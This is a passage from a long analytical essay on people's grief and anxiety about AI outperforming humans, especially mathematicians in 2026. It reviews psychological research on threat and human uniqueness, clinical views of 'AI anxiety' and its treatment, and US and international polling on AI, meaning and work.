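Kirwin Hampshire's distress is a harder case for religious writers because it is itself religious. Hampshire grieves because making discoveries was a way to reach the sacred. A person can be sure of having infinite worth and still be heartbroken at losing touch with what gave life its meaning. Telling Hampshire that we are more than our intelligence doesn't address this grief, because Hampshire prayed through the intellect.

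Religious writers can reply that there are other ways. Huffington lists prayer, nature, music, friendship, service and solitude, and Hampshire's essay treats mathematical creation as one way among several. Leo writes that technological innovation "can represent human participation in the divine act of creation". This is generous to engineers, but it makes Hampshire's trouble worse if people take part in creation by making things and machines now do most of the making.

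Simone Weil, the French philosopher and mystic, gave an answer closer to Hampshire's question in a 1942 letter to a priest. She recalled that at 14 she had seriously thought of dying because the gifts of her brother André, one of the great mathematicians of the 20th century, made her own seem so mediocre. She grieved at the idea of being shut out of a realm of truth that only genius could enter, not at her lack of visible success. After months of darkness she became convinced that anyone could enter it, however little natural ability they had, if they longed for truth and gave it all their attention. She later wrote that an hour of honest attention to a geometry problem benefits a person spiritually even if they get no closer to solving it.

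On Weil's view, a person can reach the sacred through mathematics without being first, or even succeeding. This doesn't restore Hampshire's experience of adding something new, and Hampshire might say that Weil never had that experience to lose. Weil also came to her conviction through months of despair rather than through an argument, which suggests that even a sound argument about human worth may do little for people in the first weeks of their grief.

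## The view that the distress is a reaction to threat

Psychologists and psychiatrists study what triggers, sustains and relieves despair like Hampshire's or Weil's. They can do this without deciding whether AI has taken anything of value from anyone. On their account, the distress is the kind of reaction people have to a demotion or a divorce, and its strength depends on the person as well as on what has happened.

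### From news to distress

In 1984, the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman argued that stress depends on how a person appraises an event. The person judges, often instantly, what is at stake and what they can do about it, and feels stress when the demands seem to exceed their resources. Suppose two mathematicians read that AI has settled a famous conjecture. One is 60, has a permanent post and has always wanted to know the answer. The other is 27, has a year of funding left and had planned to spend it on that conjecture. Lazarus and Folkman would expect the younger one to suffer more, although both fully understand the news.

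They also distinguished threat, where people expect harm, from loss, where the harm has already happened. When Hugo Duminil-Copin said that OpenAI had annihilated his field, he was describing a loss. So "threat" is a slightly misleading name for this view, and a theory of anxiety about the future covers only part of what mathematicians have said.

Some workplace evidence suggests that how people see themselves matters more than how much they use AI. Finnish researchers surveyed employed adults three times between autumn 2024 and autumn 2025, starting with 2,109 people. According to the WorkAI project's *New WorkAI study*, people who tended to compare themselves with others were more exhausted, but frequent use of AI at work was not by itself associated with greater exhaustion.

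Identity threat also usually works through comparison. Being outdone hurts most in an ability central to a person's sense of self, and the rival has to be similar enough to invite comparison. A pocket calculator is too unlike a person to do this, but an AI system that reads a problem in English, tries an approach, gives it up and tries another is much more like a colleague.

Employees can feel threatened by AI in several ways at once. *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,257 employees about four of them: new demands at work, less control over their work, devalued skills and lost status. People who said that AI was changing their work used it more often and had used it for longer. Those who feared for their status tended to use it less, though the pattern was weak and inconsistent. Most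 of the researchers work for technology companies. They surveyed people only once, so they can't tell whether the fear came before the lower use.

Other psychologists separate everyday threats from existential ones. *Exploring the landscape of psychological threat* (Reiss, Leen‐Thomele and colleagues, 2021) lists five existential concerns from earlier research: death, isolation, identity, freedom and meaning. Many have an everyday counterpart. For example, missing an invitation is a small social injury, while existential isolation is the sense of being cut off from other people altogether. Some researchers have called the Covid pandemic a "super-threat" because it raised fears about death, meaning and control at once. AI in 2026 looks similar for someone like Scott Aaronson, who has written of several such fears.

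Reiss and colleagues also describe how people respond to a threat. People become anxious and alert, and may remove its source if they can. If they can't, they first push the thought away and later turn to something that restores a feeling of control, worth or belonging. They might throw themselves into a project, seek company or hold more tightly to their group's values. In many experiments, people defended their culture more strongly after researchers reminded them of their own death.

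Delayed reactions of this kind may not seem to be about machines. People who feel threatened by robots show a stronger preference for strict social ranks, according to *As robots threaten our jobs and identity*, an article on the psychology news site PsyPost. The effect disappeared when the researchers presented society as orderly. *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies* (2025) includes an analysis of a 2017 European survey of 27,901 people, in which those who felt more threatened by robots scored lower on a measure of charitable giving. This correlation doesn't show that feeling threatened reduces giving, since poorer people might both fear robots more and have less to give.

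### Defending what is distinctively human

Researchers have most often tested the idea that people defend human uniqueness. Human-uniqueness threat is the discomfort people feel when a machine shows an ability they had thought was distinctively human. Benoît Monin and Erik Santoro, psychologists then both at Stanford, became interested in this reaction when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best players of the board game Go. They noticed that people discussing such milestones often sounded defensive and soon turned to what AI still couldn't do.

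Monin and Santoro drew up a list of 20 human attributes. Ten were abilities that people share with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten, such as having a personality, being spiritual and feeling love, seemed distinctive to humans, and most of the 200 people they surveyed agreed. About 800 other people then read an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*). Monin and Santoro call this the "AI Effect".

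The psychologists ran four experiments with nearly 5,000 people in total. In one, merely mentioning that AI was advancing produced the effect. Another tested whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The psychologists had also expected people to rate abilities that AI shares, such as logic, as less important, but this didn't happen.

Simmons doesn't give the size of the increase. It could be small, because an experiment with about 400 people in each group can reliably detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). A higher rating for "having relationships" doesn't show whether participants felt any worse. They read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made such systems familiar, and Santoro and Monin ask whether people who now use these tools routinely still feel threatened or have become used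 to them.

Later experiments mostly test variations of the question instead of repeating earlier studies, and their results don't fully agree. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* reports an experiment that varied how capable robots seemed of thinking and acting for themselves. People who met the more independent robots rated that capacity as less important to being human, by 0.42 points, an effect Santoro and Monin had looked for and not found. Those participants also felt more strongly that robots threaten human distinctiveness, but this feeling accounted for only about a fifth of the shift. The rest may have come from reasoning that a capacity robots have can't be what sets people apart.

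*Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024) reports that after exposure to language models, people rated their own minds more highly but thought the attributes of a mind were less unique to humans. Seeing these attributes as less unique therefore need not lower people's opinion of their own minds.

How far ahead the machine seems may also matter. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes experiments in which people watched a robot either dancing, which made it seem to have feelings, or performing parkour. Those who saw it dance were more willing to accept harsh treatment of workers, such as invasive tracking, perhaps because the likeness had lowered their view of human beings. In a second study, with 451 participants, the researchers described some of the robots as superhuman, with abilities such as X-ray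 vision. For those robots the effect reversed, and the dancing robot made people seem more human. This suggests that people may not see a machine as a rival if it is too far ahead of them. But people don't build careers on X-ray vision, so the result may not reassure those whose careers depend on a particular ability, such as mathematicians.

*Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing a motive. Its experiments asked people to imagine robots identical to humans in looks and mind. In the first, with 204 participants, people expected to feel less comfortable with the person in a photograph if the researchers had described that person as an advanced robot. Later experiments traced the discomfort to a belief that such robots lack things like a soul or the ability to experience meaning. People may hold that belief sincerely, but they became less willing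 to grant that the robots could understand being harmed when the researchers presented them as workers in dangerous places. Since the robots' minds were the same, this suggests that people denied the robots this ability because it was convenient.

This gives some reason to be suspicious when people redefine what is distinctively human just after a machine has met the old definition. Arianna Huffington's claim that contact with the transcendent is our "ultimate superpower" may be right, but it fits this pattern closely, because "being spiritual" was on Santoro and Monin's list of distinctive attributes.

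### Losing to a machine

Few studies have directly tested what happens to people's sense of worth when AI outperforms them, and the clearest was publicized partly by a consultancy that sells AI advice. According to OwnYourAI's *Being Human in the Age of Superhuman AI*, participants played a visual puzzle game against what they believed was an AI, and the researchers used invented times to tell them they had won or lost. Those told they had lost scored lower on sense of agency, the feeling that one's own actions bring about results (4.06 against 5.00, a gap of 0.59 standard deviations), and on confidence in that kind of task (3.30 against 3.63). Their general confidence was no lower, and the two groups were about equally anxious about AI.

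The experiment compared losing to AI with beating it, but had no group that lost to a human opponent. It therefore can't show how much of the drop came from the opponent being a machine, and some of the gap may come from the pleasure of winning. General confidence also held up, as one would expect when people lose at a puzzle that is new to them. Mathematicians who lose to AI at mathematics have much less confidence from other sources.

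In doctoral research at the University of Würzburg, Grundke had people work with a machine that did job-relevant tasks better than humans. The machine was a small humanoid robot in a laboratory experiment with 104 people, and a simulated AI in an online version with 589. People felt that it threatened their status, but contrary to Grundke's expectations, those who felt more threatened were also more willing to interact with it. People may sometimes feel threatened because they recognise how useful a machine is, and the feeling need not make them withdraw.

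There is much more evidence on what happens when people think they are better than AI. *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?* (Reich and Teeny, 2025) reports eleven experiments with 6,801 people, run between June 2024 and February 2025. Participants saw a joke, drawing, poem or story labelled as the work of either generative AI or an ordinary survey taker, and rated how confident they were that they could do better. They were more confident when the label credited AI, by 0.27 standard deviations for a joke, 0.56 for a drawing and 0.67 for a story. For the poem, which was by Robert Frost, average confidence was 2.91 out of 7 among people told that a survey taker had written it and 3.74 among those told that AI had.

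The extra confidence made people more willing to write. After reading a story, 23.5% of those who credited it to AI were willing to write one themselves, compared with 14.5% of those who credited it to a person. But independent judges found that the confidence didn't make people's cartoon captions any funnier. Reich and Teeny attribute the effect to social comparison, because participants rated AI as the weaker creator. The effect shrank when the task was to summarise facts, at which people regard AI as an equal.

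If this explanation is right, people's confidence should fall once they concede that AI is ahead. Many mathematicians conceded this between May and November 2026, so the theory would predict their distress. But Reich and Teeny did not show such a fall in confidence, even for factual tasks, and their participants' careers did not depend on writing jokes.

Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment that found the opposite effect on effort. All participants rated the same three advertising slogans and could then propose one of their own. Those who thought AI had written the slogans found the task less meaningful and put in less effort. Perhaps people try to outdo a weak AI story but see nothing to add to an adequate slogan, though the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

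### Promethean shame

The philosopher Günther Anders described a similar reaction long before these experiments. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Man", 1956), he recalled taking a friend to an exhibition of machines in California in 1942. The friend fell silent, lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back. Anders thought he was ashamed to show such clumsy instruments beside such precise machines. He named the feeling "Promethean shame" after the Titan who stole fire for humankind. Tian (2026), in *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, describes it as the shame humans feel "before the perfection of the machines they have made" and notes that scholars have recently revived the idea for AI.

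The friend had little reason to be proud of the machines, because he hadn't built any of them, just as most mathematicians had no part in building the systems that now outdo them. His hands still worked as well as they had that morning, but he had started to judge them by the standard of a machine. Anders, unlike the psychologists, thought this was a mistake, and his criticism resembles Shannon Vallor's complaint about the word "superhuman".

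Anders's idea that people are ashamed of being worse than machines fits some cases of distress better than others. Hampshire, Baker and Duminil-Copin write of grief and don't say they are ashamed. Simone Weil's misery beside her brilliant brother was closer to shame, although she was comparing herself with a person. Anders also thought that people envied manufactured goods for being replaceable, since an identical light bulb can take over from a broken one but each human being dies for good. The office workers in Mond's essay, by contrast, fear that an employer will replace them as easily as a bulb.

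### AI anxiety in the clinic

Mary Alvord, a psychologist near Washington, told Scientific American for its article *‘AI Anxiety’ Is on the Rise* that clients of all ages bring her worries about AI, ranging from data privacy to human obsolescence. In the review *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, Jo (2026), a psychiatrist at Yeungnam University in South Korea, describes how psychiatrists might understand and treat such worries.

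Jo distinguishes AI anxiety from technostress, the strain of using information technology. Technostress comes from too many messages, work that follows people home, and systems that are complicated or keep changing. AI anxiety has more to do with the nature of AI, which makes decisions on its own, behaves unpredictably and raises doubts about people's place in the world. An office worker can escape much of her technostress by switching off the computer, but AI anxiety can keep a mathematician awake even if he never uses AI.

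The review sorts AI anxiety into five overlapping kinds:

- fear of failing to learn and keep up;
- fear of losing a job or a role;
- distrust of AI systems that watch people or make decisions nobody can explain;
- unease about where the boundary between humans and machines lies;
- fear of a catastrophe that threatens human survival.

Jo calls the last kind "existential", but distress like Aaronson's fits better under the second, where Jo describes a fear "that one's role may no longer be needed". The main questionnaire for AI anxiety covers learning, job loss, people's dependence on AI and humanlike machines. Someone who is secure in her job but grieving for her craft could score quite low.

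Jo regards AI anxiety as a stress that can trigger or worsen anxiety, depression and obsessive symptoms in people who are already vulnerable, rather than as a disorder. There is little direct evidence for this. In a survey of 217 Romanian adults, stress from AI technology accounted for about 12% of the variation in anxiety symptoms and just under 10% in depressive symptoms. The survey was conducted only once and used a general measure of technostress, so the association may arise because anxious people find AI more stressful.

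Jo says clinicians should first ask whether the fear rests on realistic risks or has become persistently excessive. They should also check whether the patient can still test beliefs against reality, since a worry about surveillance can become a delusion. They should then look for consequences that call for care, such as lost sleep, withdrawal from other people, failing performance at work, thoughts of suicide, or a growing reliance on chatbots in place of friends or doctors. Hampshire's essay mentions suicide, and a reader who is having suicidal thoughts needs help whether or not the essay's argument about mathematics is correct.

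Two other clinicians, Stephanie McNamara and Joseph Thornton of the University of Florida, proposed the name "artificial intelligence replacement dysfunction" in 2025 for the anxiety, sleeplessness and loss of identity of people who lose work to AI or expect to. Their article was a call to action rather than a study of patients. To justify a new diagnosis, researchers would need to show that these symptoms occur together, follow a course of their own and differ from conditions that clinicians already recognise, such as adjustment disorder. That diagnosis covers distress that follows a stressful event and is either out of proportion to it or stops the person functioning. In the 2026 review, Jo does not use the label and warns against classifying AI anxiety as a separate disorder too early. The label describes a real predicament, but there is no good evidence yet that the symptoms form a distinct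 illness.

### Treatment

Most of the treatments Jo proposes are drawn from the treatment of other problems. In cognitive behavioural therapy, a patient weighs the evidence for a frightening thought and looks for a more balanced one. A patient who thinks AI will take over their whole job might conclude instead that it will automate some tasks while judgment and responsibility remain crucial. Patients who avoid AI can start using it for easy tasks to find out whether it is as bad as they feared.

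In acceptance and commitment therapy, the patient rephrases a distressing thought instead of arguing with it. "I will fail because of AI" becomes "I am having the thought that I will fail because of AI", which creates some distance from it. The therapist then asks which relationships and roles the patient wants to keep up, and what they could do about them today, even while anxious.

Meaning-centred psychotherapy is the treatment most closely related to existential distress. Patients learn to stop equating their existence with their job, and look for meaning in their relationships, responsibilities and life stories. William Breitbart and colleagues developed it for people with advanced cancer, drawing on the work of the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl. Trials with such patients have found that it improves their sense of meaning.

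Jo also recommends limiting AI news (especially before bed), spending more time with other people, and learning how AI works and where it fails. Surveys have linked better understanding of AI to lower anxiety, and Jo cites a 2017 argument that misunderstanding adds to the fear. That may be true of the general public, but misunderstanding can hardly explain the distress of Aaronson or Dario Amodei, who understand AI about as well as anyone.

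Few researchers have tested any of these treatments on people with AI anxiety, as Jo acknowledges. The therapies have worked well elsewhere, so they are reasonable to try, but a therapist can't promise a grieving programmer the results that Breitbart obtained with cancer patients.

### What an explanation of grief leaves open

Explaining what causes an emotion doesn't show that the emotion is mistaken. A psychologist can explain a widow's grief by her attachment to her husband and the empty evenings that renew the pain, but she is still grieving a real loss. Similarly, Hampshire could accept everything in the literature on threat and reply that mathematicians are distressed because they are losing something precious.

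The causal account weakens the argument that strong distress shows a large loss. The puzzle players felt less in control after a defeat that the researchers had made up. If a false report can have that effect, a person's pain is poor evidence of what they have lost. Harvey Lederman came to much the same conclusion about his own dread. But in mathematics the reports are true, and critics who call the grief mistaken still have to argue that what AI has taken was worth little.

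Threat theory can also explain people who aren't grieving. A mathematician who now says that mathematics was always about understanding may be protecting a threatened identity, and so may a writer who now says that humans are special because they pray. If people who grieve and people who offer reassurance are both reacting to threat, the theory gives no reason to believe one group over the other, and their arguments have to be judged on their merits.

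Some of the proposed treatments do assume that the threat is limited, though. Jo's example of cognitive therapy reassures the patient with a forecast about the labour market, which could be wrong. Meaning-centred therapists may ask "What is my role that AI cannot replace?", which is risky in a year when AI has taken over many tasks people thought were safe. A patient who settles on a role and loses it two years later may be worse off. The cancer version of the therapy is more robust, since therapists don't tell a dying patient that the illness will spare her main abilities. She looks for things that matter to her even if those abilities decline.

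Treating grief as a symptom may also hide its causes. If a university stops hiring mathematicians, or a company releases 722 papers without a word to the people working on the problems, counselling the people affected changes neither decision. A profession that sends its unhappy members to therapists one by one may never discuss what it has lost. Jo partly accepts this, saying that individual therapy may not be enough when jobs are at risk. In such cases the review recommends retraining, better communication from managers and changes to the work itself.

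Clinicians can reply that they treat suffering and impairment and don't have to judge whether the grief is justified. A doctor who helps a widow sleep isn't telling her that her husband didn't matter. Justified grief can still end a marriage or lead to death, and a mathematician who can get out of bed is better able to argue with their university. Acceptance therapy fits this approach best because the therapist doesn't need to dispute the patient's belief that something irreplaceable is gone.

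The reply works less well for diagnosis. Jo asks clinicians to decide whether a patient's fear is out of proportion to the actual threat. If the patient fears unemployment, they can look at hiring figures. If he spent 24 years on a conjecture that a machine then settled, they would need to judge how much the value of those years depended on his being first, and psychiatry has no special knowledge of that. They can still ask whether he is eating, sleeping and seeing his friends.

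## How common the distress is, and what public discussion shows

Psychiatric cases and personal essays don't show how many people feel that AI has taken the point out of their lives or work, because they cover only people who ask for help or write about it. Opinion polls could show this, and pollsters now ask about AI often, especially in the United States. They find that most Americans are worried about AI, but they rarely ask about meaning, and when they do, they mostly ask people to predict what will happen.

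### Worry about AI in general

In all five recent American surveys that Roser (2026) compared in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, published by Our World in Data, more people were negative than positive about AI. He used only surveys of randomly chosen people, because polls that anyone can sign up for can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 said the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked a random sample the same question, 3% said so.

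The size of the gap between worry and optimism about AI depends on which answers people can choose. In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 adults how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. Of these, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Quinnipiac University asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, and 55% expected more harm while 34% expected more good. Quinnipiac's question had no middle answer, which probably explains much of the difference between 9% and 34%.

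*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, conducted from 24 to 28 September, about two weeks after the Navier-Stokes announcement. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and a quarter said the pace was about right. Among Democrats, 76% said it was too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. People may have said so because they feared for their job, their children or the country, so the poll can't show how many were thinking about human significance.

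YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens to pick any number of words for their feelings about advances in AI, and 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". These words suggest watchfulness and don't sound much like the reactions of Hampshire or Duminil-Copin.

### Jobs, survival and thinking for oneself

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 71% of adults in Pew's June survey thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. But this is a forecast about the labour market, and someone who dislikes their job might make it without feeling distressed.

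Many people also say they are concerned about extinction when pollsters ask about it alone. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". Roser takes the combined 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk. That is reasonable, but people can be "somewhat concerned" that something "could potentially" happen without thinking it likely.

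The share of people worried about extinction was much lower when they considered it alongside other fears. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online for Anthropic in November and December 2025. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports that 64% feared job losses, 56% losing the ability to think for themselves, and 52% misinformation. A rogue AI destroying civilisation came last, at 27%. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in how people see these risks, but the gap between 27% and 73% probably comes mostly from how the two pollsters asked. Public alarm may also have grown in the ten months between the surveys. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed.

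The fear of no longer thinking for oneself seems closer to a loss of meaning, but only about one in five people who had this fear said they would struggle if AI disappeared tomorrow, compared with roughly a third of those who didn't. So most of the worried people were not describing a dependence they had noticed in themselves. Nearly half of respondents wanted no AI involvement in their own work even for tasks at which they thought AI most capable, such as research and data analysis, and this may be more relevant to people's sense of significance. Some of them may value doing the work themselves, and others may want to keep their jobs.

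None of these questions would identify existential distress, which people can feel even with a secure salary and no expectation of catastrophe. A call-centre worker could also be very worried about jobs and human survival without ever having looked to work for meaning.

### Polls that mention meaning

The most direct survey question about meaning comes from the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) at Elon University. In July 2025, the polling firm SSRS asked a random sample of 1,005 American adults how AI was likely to affect twelve human traits by 2035. For "self-identity, meaning, and purpose in life", 42% expected more negative change than positive, 9% expected the reverse, 25% expected a balance, 10% expected little or no change, and 13% didn't know.

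Americans who expected AI to damage people's sense of purpose outnumbered those who expected it to help by more than four to one. But only two of the other eleven traits drew fewer negative answers. More people expected harm to social and emotional intelligence (55%) and to the ability to think deeply (53%). The question was also about humans in general, ten years ahead, so someone who expected other people to lose their sense of purpose may have felt secure in their own.

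The Harvard Institute of Politics polled 2,040 Americans aged 18 to 29 in November 2025 for the *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025). When asked how AI would affect work, 41% said it would make work less meaningful, 14% said more meaningful, 19% expected no difference and 25% were unsure. Worry about getting work was considerably more common, with 59% seeing AI as a threat to their job prospects.

A quarter of people being unsure is high, but not unusual for questions about AI. Eileen Yam, a Pew researcher, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that about a fifth of people choose "not sure" on some AI questions when Pew offers that option. Pollsters who leave it out are likely to collect opinions people form on the spot.

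Other polls ask whether AI can help people find or keep a sense of purpose, rather than whether it has weakened that sense. In March 2026, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,000 adults to imagine using AI to clarify their sense of purpose. 45% doubted that the result would feel like their own, and 22% thought it would, according to *Nearly half doubt a sense of purpose found with AI* (2026). Outward Intelligence's *Meaningful Purpose Study* asked how far AI tools help people stay connected to their deeper sense of purpose, and 37% answered "not at all". People could not answer that AI had weakened their sense of purpose, so the 37% could include both people who felt that loss and people who had never used a chatbot.

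People give much more positive answers when asked how AI has affected their own lives so far. MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* reports that 79% of 1,025 Americans described AI's overall influence on their life as positive and only about 4% as negative. These results differ so much from those of other polls that the respondents may have been unusually keen users. People also tend to judge their own lives more favorably than the state of the country. And someone could call AI's influence positive overall and still feel the loss of what it took away, as Steven Strogatz's mixture of exhilaration and dismay suggests.

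Pollsters would learn more by asking people whether AI has made their own skills or work matter less to them, and whether a guaranteed income would change that. They could then compare the answers before and after an event like the October release of 722 papers. The Elon University and Harvard polls both took place before AI's major mathematical results of 2026.

### The Saudi questionnaire

Some researchers have tried to measure existential distress about AI directly. In *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) report that, of 300 people in Saudi Arabia, 92.7% had anxiety about meaninglessness and 96% feared death. They warn of a possible "psychological pandemic".

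Alkhalifah and colleagues used a questionnaire that psychologists had based on the theologian Paul Tillich's account of existential anxiety. It has 13 yes-or-no statements about death, fate, emptiness, meaninglessness, guilt and condemnation. The researchers kept the statements but put "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" in front of each. They collected answers between July and December 2023 through an English-language online form that they shared on social media. Half the participants were in their twenties, and the researchers excluded anyone who reported a mental illness.

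On the two statements about meaninglessness, 80% agreed that they often felt anxious because life might have no meaning, and 82% answered "no" to "I know life has meaning". The 92.7% seems to be the share who gave the anxious answer to at least one of them, which would mean that about 70% gave it to both.

It would be very surprising if four in five people without a known mental illness did not believe that life has meaning. The statement about life's meaning is very hard to interpret because it opens with words about AI, and some people may have answered "no" because they saw no connection between its two halves. No comparison group answered the original questionnaire, so nobody can tell how much anxiety the words about AI added.

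Knowing about recent AI developments seems to have made little difference to the scores. Nearly half the participants (143 people) said they were not aware of developments such as ChatGPT, and they averaged 8.62 out of 13, compared with 8.65 for those who had tried ChatGPT. People can't be distressed by something they don't know about, so the scores probably reflected general anxiety, confusion about the wording or both. The article also gives three different figures for how many participants had jobs: 193 in the text, 97 in one table and 175 in another.

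People who strongly agreed that AI might soon replace them at work averaged 9.35, while those who strongly disagreed averaged 5.85. Fear of losing a job may lead people to doubt the point of life, or anxious people may worry more about both. The study is a useful early attempt to address the right question, but its percentages don't show how common the distress is.

### What the AI anxiety scales leave out

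Psychologists have better-tested questionnaires for AI anxiety, but these weren't designed to find people like Hampshire. The best-known scale, by Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang, has 21 statements that people rate from 1 to 7. Karakış and Erdil (2026), in *Psychological Contracts and Emotional Labor in the Age of AI*, a study of 869 employees in Türkiye, describe the four things that such scales usually cover:

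- learning anxiety, about acquiring the skills to understand AI and stay competitive (eight statements in the Wangs' scale);
- job displacement anxiety, about machines replacing human labour (six statements);
- "sociotechnical blindness", the mistaken belief that AI systems can operate without human oversight (four statements);
- "AI configuration" anxiety, a feeling of intimidation before systems that seem opaque and unpredictable (three statements).

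None of the scale's statements concern whether people's lives or skills still seem worthwhile. Total scores run from 21 to 147, with a midpoint of 84. A mathematician who agreed as strongly as possible with all six statements about job displacement and completely rejected the others would score 57. An office worker who dreaded learning new software but had no other worry about AI would score 69. A researcher who compared only the totals would conclude that the office worker was more troubled.

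The scale still suits an employer who wants to know which staff will need help with training. To study existential distress, researchers could combine it with a questionnaire on meaning in life, such as the one Huang and colleagues gave to Chinese students.

### Who writes about it, and how others reply

Roser made his comparison because the online debate is a poor guide to what most people think. In a small illustrative sample of twelve people who expressed grief or a sense of loss in public during 2026, seven do mathematics or theoretical computer science for a living, and none drives a lorry or works in a call centre. The twelve are the mathematicians Hampshire, Baker, Yu, Duminil-Copin, Strogatz and Isabelle Gallagher; the computer scientist Aaronson; Strickler and the writer of The Algorithmic Bridge; the web developer Frost; the student Jiao; and the Hacker News commenter Boggan. People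 who think and write for a living have most reason to feel threatened by a machine that does both, and they are also best able to publish essays about it.

The timing of these posts is just as uneven. Hampshire wrote in July, soon after AI had refuted several conjectures; Baker and Aaronson wrote in the week of the Navier-Stokes announcement; and Duminil-Copin and Boggan responded to the October release. Each announcement set off a wave of posts, so the number of posts over the year would reflect the news as much as anyone's lasting state of mind. People usually write when the feeling is strongest, and few return months later to say they got used to it.

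Some people also stay silent. Strickler held back his essay for more than a month, and the public knows of Yu's sadness only because Baker quoted her message to a private group. People who have seen how others respond to such confessions online may decide not to share their own.

Replies tend to take one of four forms. Some console, as mathematicians did when they said there would still be plenty to understand and teach. Others mock, as in the jibes about a guild that Strogatz described. A third group denies that AI can really think, a view that Mond no longer bothers to answer and that the results of 2026 have made very hard to defend in mathematics. The rest agree, sometimes more bleakly than the original writer. Jason Polak, for example, told Lederman that most people can't find real meaning in games.

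The proportions would vary from one site to another because each attracts different readers. People who comment on Aaronson's blog have chosen to read him, so a hundred sympathetic replies there would not show how common that sympathy is among the general public.

Essayists also see their own concerns in the polls. Conti (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*, argues that Americans' various complaints about AI express a "largely inarticulate intuition" that AI is incompatible with a free society. Conti is troubled by the loss of human distinctiveness now that people are no longer the only users of language. But he complains that opponents of AI talk overwhelmingly about its economic effects and that no political leader has addressed this deeper loss. If the loss troubled much of the public, politicians would probably have noticed by now.

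### Differences by country, age and occupation

Americans are gloomier about AI than most people. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that most Americans think AI's impact on society today is mixed, but 35% call it negative and only 10% positive. King's College London found that 41% of the British public were afraid of AI and only 24% thought it was positive for humanity. Women were much less positive than men.

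People in wealthy countries with many daily users of AI tend to be more afraid of what it will do, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Within the United States, however, the Anthropic survey found that 54% of people who used AI at work every day feared job losses, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it at all, so the national pattern doesn't show that using AI makes people afraid. A better explanation may be that rich countries have more white-collar workers, whose jobs AI affects first. These international surveys measure general feelings about AI, so they can't show whether a loss of meaning is mainly a Western complaint.

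Young Americans' opinions have changed the most. In 2021, 31% of adults under 30 told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI, and in 2026 it was 55%. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern peaked at 59% in 2023 and has since fallen to 47%. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years. This trend fits Owen Yingling's worry about how his generation will "become anyone", but it also fits ordinary fear of unemployment. Concern about AI doesn't always go with expecting job losses, since Americans aged 65 and over are the most concerned group (59%) and the least likely to expect fewer jobs (63%). Many of them have retired, so they are probably worried about something other than their own livelihood. The survey doesn't show whether that is human significance, scams or their grandchildren's prospects.

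There is less evidence on how distress varies by occupation. In the Anthropic survey, 61% of workers in education and in arts and design feared that people would lose the ability to think for themselves, compared with 39% of construction workers. This fits the idea that distress is concentrated among people who work with their minds, although teachers may be worrying more about their pupils than about themselves.

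National polls include too few mathematicians to reveal much about them. By Braverman's count, the United States has about 8,000 academic research mathematicians, or roughly one in 34,000 adults. Only about one in 16 polls of 2,140 people would include one, and even Anthropic's much larger survey probably included only one or two. If every mathematician in the country were in despair, national results would barely change. Essays are little better as evidence about the profession, because even if 80 American mathematicians had published laments, they would be only 1% of the total. Avigad finds his colleagues' responses generally positive, while Ono met an angry audience at Berkeley, and both accounts could be accurate.

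A loss of meaning is therefore not limited to people who write essays. Boggan had no career in mathematics, and four in ten young Americans expect work to become less meaningful. But the share of people who feel that AI has already taken the meaning out of their own life or work is probably far smaller, and a good survey of mathematicians, translators or illustrators would measure it better than another national poll.

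## Whether working with AI takes the meaning out of work

The young Americans who told pollsters that AI would make work less meaningful were predicting its effects. Researchers have also studied people who already use AI at work, through long interviews, short experiments and large surveys. The results seem to conflict, since people in the interviews describe a serious loss while the surveys show hardly any change on average. Much of the conflict comes from differences in whom the researchers studied and how much of the work the AI did.

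### A year with cancer specialists

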